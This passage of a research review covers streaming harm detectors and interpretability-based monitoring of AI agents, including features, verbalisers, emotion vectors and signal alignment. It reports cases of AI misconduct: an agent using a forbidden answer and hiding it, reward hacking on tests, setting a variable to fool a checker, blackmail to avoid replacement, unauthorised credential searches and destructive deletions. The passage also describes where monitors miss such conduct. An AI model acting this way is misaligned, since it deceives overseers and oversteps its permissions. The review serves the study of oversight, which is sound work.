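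To correct this, Lenin and colleagues generated 106,043 further responses with the onset of harm built in, so they knew exactly where it started. About half of the harmful responses began harmlessly. They trained the model further on the new responses and averaged the resulting weights with the old ones. F1 over six test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6 per cent, and false alarms fell by 38 per cent. Because these responses were generated for the purpose, the shift to harm may be clearer in them than in ordinary use.

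In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) train a detector on existing responses, using Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model that classifies each token, to mark where harm begins. They place the onset at the first of two consecutive tokens that the guard model flags. It flagged such a pair in 88.4 per cent of the harmful training responses. In the rest, they labelled the sampled tokens "safe" and only the last token "harmful", which trains the new detector to miss much of the harm that Qwen3Guard-Stream missed.

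Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, do without token labels altogether. They decompose the activations of a guard model that normally judges finished text into sparse features. For each safe or unsafe example, they keep a feature's highest activation, then rate the feature by how well it separates the two groups:

rating = (unsafe mean − safe mean) ÷ (unsafe standard deviation + safe standard deviation)

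Fang and colleagues keep the 32 features with the highest ratings. A token's risk is the sum of these features' activations, each multiplied by the feature's rating. The method relies on a trained guard model, trained sparse features and labels for whole examples, although they call it training-free.

They also asked people to mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses. The positions of NExT-Guard's alarms were distributed much like the marked onsets, whereas an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to fire too early. If the smaller version that Zibakhsh and colleagues used does the same, their detector was trained on onsets that are too early. But the comparison covers only the overall distributions, which could match even if many individual alarms were misplaced. The researchers also chose responses in which the unsafe part was easy to locate.

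NExT-Guard's higher overall accuracy also depends on one test set, SafeRLHF. Its average F1 on responses is 84.3 per cent, 7.3 points above the best streaming alternative. On SafeRLHF it scores 88.8 and no other detector exceeds 63.7, but it trails on BeaverTails and is almost level on Aegis 2.0.

### How much harmful text gets out

The detection delay is the number of tokens between the onset of harm and the alarm. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured it on 813 harmful responses in which the first unsafe sentence was marked. Their detector, ToRA, runs a lightly modified copy of the upper half of the model alongside the original and shares the original's stored keys and values. They compared ToRA with its teacher and with SingProbe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, and set the thresholds to flag at most 5 or 1 per cent of safe validation responses.

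| Detector | Caught at 5% | Median delay at 5% | Caught at 1% | Median delay at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |

Reducing false alarms delays detection and increases the number of missed responses. The delays presumably include only the responses each detector caught, so a detector that misses the difficult ones could look faster than it is.

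ADTGuard scores each new token before releasing it, so the user receives the tokens before the one that triggers the alarm, but not that token itself. In one example, a user asks for euphemisms to ridicule someone's weight, and the model supplies taunts that it presents as light-hearted. The score first passes 0.5 at token 105, a formatting mark, after ADTGuard has released 104 tokens containing four of the taunts. Stopping there prevents six more taunts and a closing reassurance, 132 tokens in all.

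The formatting mark isn't harmful in itself. The score at token 105 reflects all the text up to that point, so it can cross the threshold well after the text that made it rise. A detection this late would still count as a complete success under streaming F1. Wei and colleagues chose the example from six candidates to show the detector working, so it doesn't indicate how much harmful text usually appears before detection.

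A system could reduce the exposure by always holding back a few tokens. With a ten-token buffer, an alarm up to ten tokens after the onset would still come before the user saw any harmful text. Li, Wu and colleagues measured about 22 milliseconds a token for Qwen3-8B, so at that speed the buffer would delay the start of the answer by roughly a fifth of a second. A buffer of this size would not have held back all four suggestions in ADTGuard's example.

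## Internal features tracked through Claude's agent transcripts

The detectors in the preceding section look for harmful text. An AI agent, a model that runs commands and uses software tools to complete a task, can also do harm through its actions, even if everything it writes looks routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to selected partners, describes an attempt to detect such actions from the model's internal activations. The researchers tracked sparse features through transcripts, which record what the agent read, wrote and did. They also used an activation verbaliser, a model that describes the activation at one token in words.

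### From a feature's peak to human review

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Unlike the transcoders behind attribution graphs, it reconstructs the same activation that it reads. The monitoring then worked in five steps:

1. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of examples for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and the researchers used them to find matching features. They added others that they had noticed in individual transcripts.
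2. They periodically sampled transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in a transcript.
3. They flagged a transcript if this peak was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
4. A pipeline based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
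5. After a further filter for worrying behaviour, people read the most concerning groups.

The threshold is relative, so if new transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about 1 per cent of them, however well or badly the model behaves. With 50 independent features, about 40 per cent of transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would trigger at least one flag. Longer transcripts also have more chances to reach a high peak. The flags help people decide what to read, but they don't measure how often the model misbehaves.

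In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the agent searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the agent without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered doing so. The workaround was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions.

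The pipeline selected these transcripts for their high activations, so we can't use them to estimate how reliably the features accompany misconduct. For that, we would need to know how many flagged transcripts were harmless and how many transcripts with misconduct the pipeline missed, and Anthropic reports neither. A Claude model also did the first sorting, so the reviewers never saw anything it wrongly discarded.

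The feature names are interpretations too. For each feature, Anthropic shows the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes, but a feature can activate on more than its name suggests, as the "bomb" feature did on a username. The researchers sometimes fixed training problems they found with the pipeline, but they never trained the model directly on the feature activations. Doing so might have taught the model to avoid activating the features without changing its behaviour.

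### An answer the agent was told not to read

The most complete example comes from an internal coding session with an early version of the model. The instructions barred the agent from reading database records that contained the answer to its task. The table lists the events in order.

| What the model did or wrote | Active features | What the verbaliser reported |
|---|---|---|
| While debugging a separate problem, it wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results | None of concern | – |
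| It observed that it now had the data | Cheating, privileged information, "point of no return" | It couldn't undo having seen the answer |
| It reasoned that the access was unintentional | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" | Momentum towards self-justification |
| It submitted the leaked value without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation | A strategy to cheat and keep "plausible deniability" |

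Anthropic interprets the lack of feature activity in the first row as a sign that the broad query was an accident. That may be right, but a missing feature is weak evidence. In another episode, the agent deleted a test file, and the verbaliser's output mentioned a grader on about 10 per cent of the tokens, yet the researchers found no feature for awareness of a grader. They suspect that their autoencoder was too small to have learned one. If so, it could also miss an intention to look up the answer.

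The last row is less informative than it seems, because the model wrote that its interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anyone reading its reasoning could have caught the cover-up, and the feature for avoiding suspicion may just have responded to those words. The features in the third row are more informative, because there the model only claimed an accident. Anthropic infers that the model treated this claim as something of an excuse, but that inference depends heavily on the label "theft rationalisation" being accurate.

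Internal signals are more useful when the agent doesn't write down its motive. In one training transcript, the task forbade macros (small automation scripts). The agent used them anyway and set an otherwise unused variable to claim that it hadn't. It wrote nothing about being graded, but the verbaliser described the variable as a marker meant to fool a checker. Anthropic didn't test whether this apparent awareness of a grader influenced what the agent wrote.

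### How the verbaliser learns to describe an activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how Anthropic trains the verbaliser. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer that h came from, sees only that description and tries to recover the original numbers:

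description = verbaliser(h)

error = |h − reconstructor(description)|²

The reconstructor learns to reduce the error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. To get readable text, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The finished NLAs explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the descriptions lose some information.

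This training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. The two models could even develop a private code that looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

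The descriptions contain many false claims. Given a text on Korean historical records, the verbaliser might name a source that the text never mentions. Claims were more often correct when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes. They also report that the descriptions generally agree strongly with sparse features.

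They tested causal influence by editing a description, converting both versions back into activations and steering the model with the difference between them. In the first test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". Replacing the rabbit with a mouse in the description changed the rhyme to match about half the time. The second test is more convincing because the edited words don't appear in the answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common.

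The researchers looked for unspoken suspicion of being tested by running the verbaliser on 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a response if any description mentioned an evaluation. More than 5 per cent of responses met this criterion in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced the suspicion. Only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts met it, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

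The method can still miss suspicion that the model states openly. In a blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer responses than reading the text did, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. Even the descriptions generated from tokens next to an explicit statement of suspicion didn't mention it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a separate probe for evaluation awareness, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's reports.

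All the measured error rates concern claims about the input text, which researchers can check, but they can't check in the same way whether the model was "worried" about a penalty. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model it describes, so it may infer a plausible motive from the situation that an activation encodes. It could repeat that inference at many tokens even if it is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and NLAs for several open models, so others can test the method. But Mythos Preview's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't replay its transcripts to check the readings in the system card. The team plans to include NLA checks for evaluation awareness in future audits.

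### Steering that works against expectation

To find out which internal states cause destructive actions, Anthropic researchers cut real coding transcripts just before such an action, such as deleting files without being asked. They then let the model continue while steering it at every token. Three groups of steering vectors had reliable effects.

| Vectors added | Thinking before acting | Destructive actions |
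|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as "frustration" and "paranoia" | More | Fewer |
| Careful personality traits, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

Surprisingly, the model takes more destructive actions when it is more relaxed. The researchers suggest that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risks.

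Transcripts without steering showed the same pattern, with stronger positive vectors and weaker negative ones just before destructive actions. However, the comparison was with moments just before the model paused to think, so the difference might separate acting from thinking in general, whether or not the action is dangerous. Comparing destructive actions with equally quick harmless ones would settle this.

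The other unexpected result came from steering an "unsafe and risky code" feature. In one transcript, the agent was searching for login credentials it had no permission to use. Weakening the feature made the agent return to ordinary methods. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the agent called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misconduct, and stronger steering then led to refusals.

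Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. At low strength it brings the idea to mind, and at high strength it triggers a refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative and intense, which fits this explanation, but the similarity is slight. The top three each have a cosine of 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for less than 2 per cent of its squared length.

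This complicates the monitoring described earlier, because a peak in such a feature could precede either the forbidden action or a refusal. The researchers also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A feature that promoted misconduct in one version of the model may not do so in the next, so researchers would need to repeat the steering tests as training continues.

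### The "desperate" vector during repeated failures

The emotion vectors come from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, who studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, then averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards:

vector for an emotion = average for its stories − average over all emotions

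They also removed directions that varied strongly in emotionally neutral text. A high value means the activation resembles those from stories about that emotion.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a dose of a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to a dangerous level. Each reading reflects the emotion most relevant to the text at that token, which may be the user's, a fictional character's or the assistant's, so a plot of the readings over a transcript doesn't show a lasting mood. Readings at the last formatting token before a response had a correlation of 0.87 with the average over the next 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for readings at the final token of the user's message.

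Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives a shorter account, following the "desperate" vector through a programming task. The model had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. The vector's activation was low during the first attempt, which was correct but too slow, and rose after each failure. It spiked when the model considered exploiting a mathematical property that all the test cases shared. It subsided once this shortcut passed the tests, although the program didn't work for other lists.

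Across a set of similar tasks, steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, often with outbursts in capital letters. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical, so a monitor that looked for emotional language would have missed those cases.

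The researchers found a similar effect in a test where an early version of Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail a manager to avoid being replaced. Without steering, it did so in 22 per cent of runs. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the rate was 72 per cent with steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and zero with the opposite steering. The "desperate" vector first rose while the model was reading other people's desperate emails, which also shows why locality matters.

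The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that the vectors should be called "functional emotions". Fear narrows people's attention and speeds up their decisions, but Goldenberg and Gross see no comparable change in how Claude processes information. They think the vectors represent the concepts of emotions instead. Even if they are right, a monitor can still use the signal as long as it predicts behaviour.

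Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises a more direct problem for monitoring, which is that the vectors may track situations that people tend to describe in emotional language, such as having few options left. In one episode, Mythos Preview had to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector fell when the model settled on a trivial approach, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that these changes follow the model's situation more closely than any real success. The vectors could still reflect emotion, since the model may have represented the proof as correct.

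"Calm" reduced cheating in Sonnet 4.5, but "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions in Mythos Preview, so the results don't support treating negative emotions alone as a warning sign. The models and tasks differ, but a monitor that tracked only desperation could miss an agent that is about to delete files while its "relaxed" representation is active.

Peiris notes that Anthropic reports emotion vectors for the task-failure episodes and sparse features for the cover-ups, but never both for the same episode. Running the emotion vectors on the leaked-answer transcript would show whether they respond to concealment. In the programming task, sparse features could show whether a representation of cheating appears before desperation rises. If it does, desperation is less likely to be the initial cause of the cheating. Peiris had only the published card, so Anthropic would have to run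 these tests.

### Unsafe tool use without harmful text

Anthropic's pipeline starts from a list of concepts, so it could miss kinds of risk that aren't on it. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) studied a kind of risk that is easy to overlook. An agent asked only to review an invoice might pay the right amount to the right company. No single message looks harmful, and the payment is unsafe only because the user never authorised it.

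They used pairs of agent transcripts to compare this kind of risk with openly harmful content. In the tool-use pairs, the messages and the final action were identical, but the unsafe version was missing some information from the description of the tool the agent called. In the content pairs, one transcript contained harmful content and the other was safe. For each risk, they subtracted the safe group's average last-token activation from the unsafe group's to get a direction, so a high score along it means "unsafe".

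Guard models ranked the harmful-content pairs correctly more than 70 per cent of the time but did no better than chance on the tool-use pairs. Their internal activations still separated the tool-use pairs with up to 94 per cent accuracy, and those of general-purpose models did so with up to 98 per cent. When the researchers removed the same information from a tool the agent never called, accuracy fell to near chance, so the signal depends on the tool the agent used.

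The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were almost orthogonal, with a cosine near zero in most layers. Unstable estimates don't explain this, because when Jiao and Anderson estimated the same direction from separate halves of the data, the cosine between the two estimates reached 0.81 in a Qwen model and 0.87 in a Llama model. Each direction also ranked pairs of its own kind better than pairs of the other kind, so a probe trained on harmful content can't be relied on to detect unsafe tool use.

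The tool-use pairs, however, only test whether a call fits an incomplete tool description, which is a different problem from an unauthorised payment. Jiao and Anderson's detector, TACIT, covers more kinds of risk and was trained on six sets of labelled agent transcripts. A simple linear version using Qwen3-4B had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe transcripts) of 80.7 per cent, compared with 62.3 per cent for the best guard model.

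Most of that lead disappeared on unfamiliar data. When the researchers left each test set out of training, the linear version scored 62.6 per cent with Qwen and 58.3 with Llama, against 61.1 for the best guard. A version that combines several layers scored 65.7 and 63.5. Detecting unsafe tool use in general therefore seems much harder than separating the matched pairs.

Unlike Anthropic's monitoring, TACIT also feeds the finished transcript to a separate model and reads that model's activations instead of the agent's. Researchers can therefore use it on agents whose weights are private, including those built on GPT-4o, but its score reflects how the separate model represents the agent's actions, not what led the agent to take them. TACIT gives one score per transcript, and because the researchers trained it on complete transcripts, scores taken partway through might not mean the same thing.

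## Placing responses of different lengths on a common timeline

To average a signal over many responses, a researcher has to decide which tokens correspond across them. Token 50 is halfway through a 100-token response but near the start of a 1,000-token one. The table compares how seven cases handle this and how each connects what the model represents with what its components do.

| Case | Signal recorded | Unit of time | Anchor | Link between representation and circuit | Causal test |
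|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakScope, by He and colleagues | Probe score and two attention heads | Token | Start of the response | Correlation across prompts | None |
| *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | Refusal probe score | Token, rescaled to 0–100 | Closing tokens of the thinking | The probe's weights score each head's output | Removing heads |
| Merrill and Srivastava | Deception rate, activations, attention patterns | Sentence | Commitment sentence | One classifier combines both | Patching and steering heads |
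| Lindsey and colleagues | Attribution graphs | Selected tokens | A chosen word, such as "However" | Graph from features to an output token | Suppressing or activating features |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Harm probe score | Token, rescaled in two parts | Start of the thinking | None | None |
| Kelp and TRACE | Harm score | Token | Start of the response | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview transcripts | Sparse features, verbaliser descriptions | Token, grouped by action | The agent's actions | None | Steering, mostly in other transcripts |

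Only He and colleagues record both a probe's output and the activity of named attention heads at every token. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* scores its attention heads only where the drop in refusal occurs.

### The same two responses under different rules

In an invented example, one response has 100 tokens and another has 1,000. In both, a refusal score (high means "refusing") is 1 for the first 20 tokens, −1 for the last five, and 0 in between. The three simplest ways to define the position of token t in a response of n tokens are its distance from the start, t, its distance from the end, n − t, and its rescaled position, 100 × t/n. Averaging the two responses' scores at each position gives different results under each definition.

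| Position used | The refusal in the average | The final drop in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Token number from the start | 1 for tokens 1–20 | −0.5 at tokens 96–100, and −1 at tokens 996–1,000 |
| Distance from the end | 0.5 at distances 80–99, and 1 at distances 980–999 | −1 for the last five tokens |
| Rescaled to 0–100 | 1 up to position 2, then 0.5 up to position 20 | −0.5 from 95 to 99.5, then −1 |

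After rescaling, the refusals end at positions 20 and 2. Between those positions the average is one half, a level neither response shows, and a reader could mistake it for a refusal that weakens gradually. Counting tokens from the start keeps the refusal intact but spreads the drop across different positions, while counting from the end keeps the drop intact but spreads out the refusal.

Another problem with counting from the start is that short responses drop out of the average. Suppose half the responses are 50-token refusals that score 0.9 throughout, and the other half are 500-token answers that score 0.1 throughout. The average is 0.5 up to token 50 and then falls to 0.1, although no response's score changed. Plots should show how many responses contribute at each token. Counting from the end has the same problem in reverse, and a live monitor can't use it.

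Rescaling keeps every response in the average, but the result depends on what the researcher rescales. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* puts the prompt and the thinking on a single scale. A 100-token prompt then fills half the scale if the thinking has 100 tokens, but only 9 per cent if it has 1,000. Even if the score jumped at the start of the thinking in every response, the average would show a slope. This could explain some of the gradual rise before the plateau. It is less likely to distort the cliff, because the closing tokens always land at the end of the scale.

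Chrabąszcz and colleagues avoid the problem at the start of the thinking by rescaling the prompt to 0–100 and the thinking to 100–200, but events inside the thinking can still blur. Dividing the scale into bins also shrinks short events. With 100 bins, each bin holds ten tokens of the long response in the example, so its five-token drop from 0 to −1 appears as −0.5.

Sentence numbers are hard to compare between models whose sentences differ in length. In Merrill and Srivastava's data, the R1-distilled Qwen 7B model and GPT-OSS-20B both write about 44 sentences of reasoning. Qwen's sentences average 14.5 words and GPT-OSS's 9.2, so Qwen has written about 1.6 times as many words by the same sentence number. Merrill and Srivastava convert sentence numbers to percentages to compare where commitment occurs, but this brings back the distortions of rescaling.

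Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, compare hidden states by reasoning step. The hidden states of correct and incorrect solutions are similar in the early steps and diverge in the late ones, and a classifier can predict the outcome partway through with an AUROC of up to 0.87. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) scores the text every 32 characters to compare models that split text into different tokens.

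Aligning responses to an event means labeling the event token 0 and counting tokens in both directions from it. If the event is the last word of an apology, refusals of 10 and 40 tokens end at the same point, and distances are still measured in tokens. Showing the final drop requires a second plot aligned to the end of the response. Lindsey and colleagues' graphs and Anthropic's transcripts already use events as reference points, but they follow individual responses rather than averages.

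The researcher has to choose the event used to align responses without looking at the signal being plotted. If 1,000 responses of independent noise, each with 100 values, are aligned at their highest values, their average has a sharp peak about 2.5 standard deviations high. Merrill and Srivastava define a commitment sentence by a jump in the deception rate, so a plot of that rate around the sentence must show a jump. A change in a probe score or attention pattern at the same sentence is real evidence, because neither was used to select it.

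### Elastic matching

Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets the timeline stretch in some places and shrink in others. *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated users, describes it as suited to sequences that differ in length or speed. DTW pairs the first tokens of two responses and the last tokens, and looks for the cheapest route between them that never goes backwards in either response. If c(i, j) is the difference in score between token i of one response and token j of the other, the cheapest route to that pair costs

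C(i, j) = c(i, j) + the smallest of C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) and C(i−1, j−1)

In the example, DTW can pair the 20 refusing tokens one to one, match the short response's 75 neutral tokens to the long one's 975, and pair the last five. All the paired scores are equal, so the average keeps both the refusal and the drop. The computation grows with the product of the two lengths, from 100,000 token pairs here to 400 million for two responses of 20,000 tokens each.

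However, DTW discards duration. A 20-token refusal and a 500-token one would match perfectly, although the researcher might want to study that difference. DTW also pairs chance peaks, which makes unrelated trajectories look more alike. Limiting how far the route can stray reduces this problem, but a tight limit would rule out the match in the example, where the two drops are 900 tokens apart. To compare a probe with a head, a researcher must also apply the same route to both signals, since separate routes could remove any lag between them.

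None of the seven cases uses DTW, and it seems rare in work on hidden states generally. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) uses it to match speech frames with text tokens by their activations. The study computes the match at one layer and keeps it fixed while comparing other layers. The results depended more on the DTW settings when the match came from layer 0 than from layer 5, 10 or 20, so a safety study that borrowed the method would need to compute the match at several layers. *FinChain* (2025) applies DTW to the text of financial reasoning and counts two steps as similar only if both their meanings and their results agree.

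### Finding the event in the signal

Change-point detection looks for the positions where a signal's behaviour shifts, and these can then serve as anchors. The offline version works on a finished response. As *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) explains, it divides the signal into segments and minimises

total cost = sum of the segments' costs + a penalty for the number of segments

That study applies the method to checkpoints saved during a model's training. The method would also work on a refusal score, but the penalty determines which events it finds. If the cost is the squared distance from each segment's average, a break after the refusal in the 1,000-token example lowers the cost by 19.8, and a second break before the final drop lowers it by another 5.0. With a penalty of 10 per break, the method finds the end of the refusal but misses the drop.

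The online version has to decide while the text is still arriving. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as detecting a shift from a baseline with little delay and few false alarms. A standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

S(t) = max[0, S(t−1) + log(p₁(x)/p₀(x))]

Here p₁(x) and p₀(x) are the probabilities of the current observation x after and before the change. Suppose the log terms are −0.5, −0.5, 1, 1 and 1, and the alarm threshold is 2.5. The running total is 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, so the alarm comes at the fifth token. The total was last zero at the second token, so the estimated change is at the third. The third token is the better anchor for aligning responses, because the alarm time also depends on the threshold.

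*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies this theory to the point where a response starts to make things up. With one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. A recurrent network that acts as a learned CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens, and a linear score on each token took 31. Most of the network's advantage came from scoring each token better, and about a quarter came from accumulating evidence over time. The measured delays cover only the onsets that the detectors caught, which were under a third of the total. Aligning responses to these alarms would therefore leave out most of the relevant cases, and probably the hardest ones.

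Itkin's detector uses text statistics, log-probabilities and a measure of whether one text supports another, not hidden states. The closest work that uses hidden states may be by Alvarez and Baheri. Itkin describes it as locating the first error in a reasoning chain from an excursion in the geometry of the hidden states. None of the seven safety cases uses a change-point method on its signals.

*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) scores windows of 64 tokens on measures such as uncertainty and repetition. Before adding up the evidence, it ranks each window against reference windows from about the same position in other responses, so that a score that always rises late in a response no longer looks like an event. This technique could transfer directly to probe scores.

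### Length can change a summary without any alignment

Reducing each trajectory to one number avoids the need for a shared timeline, but the number may still depend on length. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied the path of the hidden state while models solved problems in programming, mathematics and logic. They sampled the state every ten tokens and calculated

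directness = distance from first state to last ÷ total length of the path

The directness of a random path is roughly 1/√n after n steps, so it falls from 0.10 at 100 steps to 0.03 at 1,000 even if the path's behaviour doesn't change. Models write more on harder problems, and the paths for those problems were less direct before any correction for length. The researchers then fitted directness to the logarithm of the token count, separately for each model and layer, and analysed the residuals. After this correction, harder problems tended to have more direct paths.

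The reversal is clear in programming, where the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was +0.41 for reasoning models and −0.04 for comparable chat models. In logic the medians were +0.26 and +0.24. In mathematics they were +0.05 and −0.11, so there was hardly a reversal. Because difficulty and length rise together, an error at extreme lengths in the curve fitted for the correction can look like an effect of difficulty. Gjølbye and colleagues also tried other curves and compared responses of similar length to check for this. Studies that summarise a probe trajectory by its peak or its volatility need similar checks.

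### Lining up a probe and a head in one response

Two signals from the same response already share a timeline, but a researcher can still introduce a false lag between them. To avoid this, the researcher should take both signals' values from the same token position in the same pass through the model, and use the same convention for which token a score belongs to.

The choice of layer also affects when a signal appears. With the text held fixed, an attention head in layer 21 can affect a layer-25 probe at the same token, but it can affect that probe at a later token only if heads in layers 22 to 25 carry the information forward. A probe on the output of layer 21 would detect the head's effect only at the same token. In the R1-distilled models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* also finds that the drop is larger in deeper layers, so changing the layer can change the size of an event. Researchers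 should read both signals at the same layer where possible, or report the gap between layers.

The probe score and the head's values also need to be averaged over the same window, or both left raw. Averaging over the latest 16 tokens delays a signal by 7.5 tokens on average, so if a researcher smooths only the probe score this way, the head will appear to change first even if the two change together.

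### Lagged correlation

Lagged correlation measures whether one signal tends to follow the other. If a(t) is a head's refusal contribution and b(t) is a probe score,

r(k) = correlation between a(t) and b(t + k), over all tokens where both exist

A peak at a positive k means the head leads by k tokens. Suppose the head's values are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, and the probe's are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0. At lag 0 the correlation is −0.22, and at lag 2 it is 1. The sign of the correlation depends on what a high score means. In JailbreakScope a high probe score means "safe", so the correlation would be negative when the refusal head and the probe agree.

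He and colleagues calculate their correlations across prompts, with no lag over tokens, and none of the other six cases reports a lagged correlation between a probe and a head. Anyone who adds one will have to account for slow changes, because two signals that drift in the same direction will correlate even if nothing connects them. For example, if two signals each fall steadily from 1 to 0 over 100 tokens, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, their expected correlation is about 0.9. A refusal head and a refusal probe could easily both fall like this just because apologies come early in a response.

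Signals without a trend can also mislead if each value resembles the one before. If neighbouring values in both signals have a correlation of 0.95, the effective number of independent observations is roughly

n × (1 − 0.95²) ÷ (1 + 0.95²)

For this purpose, 1,000 tokens are equivalent to about 51 independent ones. Two unrelated signals of this kind would often reach a correlation of 0.2 by chance, but a standard test that treated all 1,000 tokens as independent would call any correlation above about 0.06 significant.

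As a check, researchers can correlate the changes from token to token, a(t) − a(t−1) and b(t) − b(t−1), instead of the values. In the example of two falling signals, this differencing turns each trend into a constant, and the expected correlation drops to zero. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) similarly measures the distance between whole hidden states at neighbouring tokens. A distance has no sign, so it shows that the state moved but not whether it moved towards refusal. A lagged correlation should therefore use differences in the scores themselves.

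Differencing magnifies noise and can hide a real connection that develops slowly. It also doesn't remove effects that both signals share at particular tokens. For example, if the head and the probe both jump at every full stop, their changes will correlate throughout the response.

To test for these shared patterns, the researcher shuffles the pairings many times, matching the head's trajectory from one response with the probe's trajectory from another. If the mismatched pairs correlate as strongly as the true ones, the correlation comes from a shape common to all the responses. The swapped responses should be similar in length and outcome, and ideally answer the same kind of request, or the test will be too easy to pass. Shuffling the tokens within a response also makes the test too easy, because it destroys the slow changes that cause misleading correlations.

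The test needs to account for the search over lags. Trying every lag from −20 to +20 gives 41 chances to find a high correlation, so we should compare the highest correlation in the real data with the highest across the same lags in each shuffled set. If the highest correlation in 4 of 999 shuffled sets equals or exceeds the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005.

### When the head moves first

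Even a lag that passes these tests doesn't show that the head caused the probe score to change. An earlier layer might detect that the apology is over and affect the head immediately but the probe score only several tokens later. Removing the head would then leave the probe score unchanged.

The head could also change the probe's output through the generated text rather than by an internal route. For example, it could make "However" more likely, and the probe could respond to that word. A replay on fixed text would miss this effect.

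One signal may cause a change in another without changing at an earlier token. When a layer-21 head changes a layer-25 probe's output within a single forward pass, both signals change at the same token.

To test whether the head matters, a researcher can replay the response, replace the head's output at the tokens where it leads, and check whether the probe score still changes afterward. Repeating this with random heads from the same layer provides a control. If the score still changes, the head was probably not needed for that change, although other heads may have compensated. If the change disappears, the researcher can let the model continue writing from that point with the head still altered to see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

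## Why signals become harder to interpret in long responses

Comparing scores across a response assumes that a score means the same thing at token 2,000 as at token 20. Researchers usually fit their probes and choose their attention heads on prompts or short texts, then apply them to everything the model writes. Length alone can make this fail, as it did when the Gemini probes trained on short prompts missed attacks in long ones. Even if a detector handles long inputs well, a signal can fail because its meaning changes.

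### A direction that reverses during a conversation

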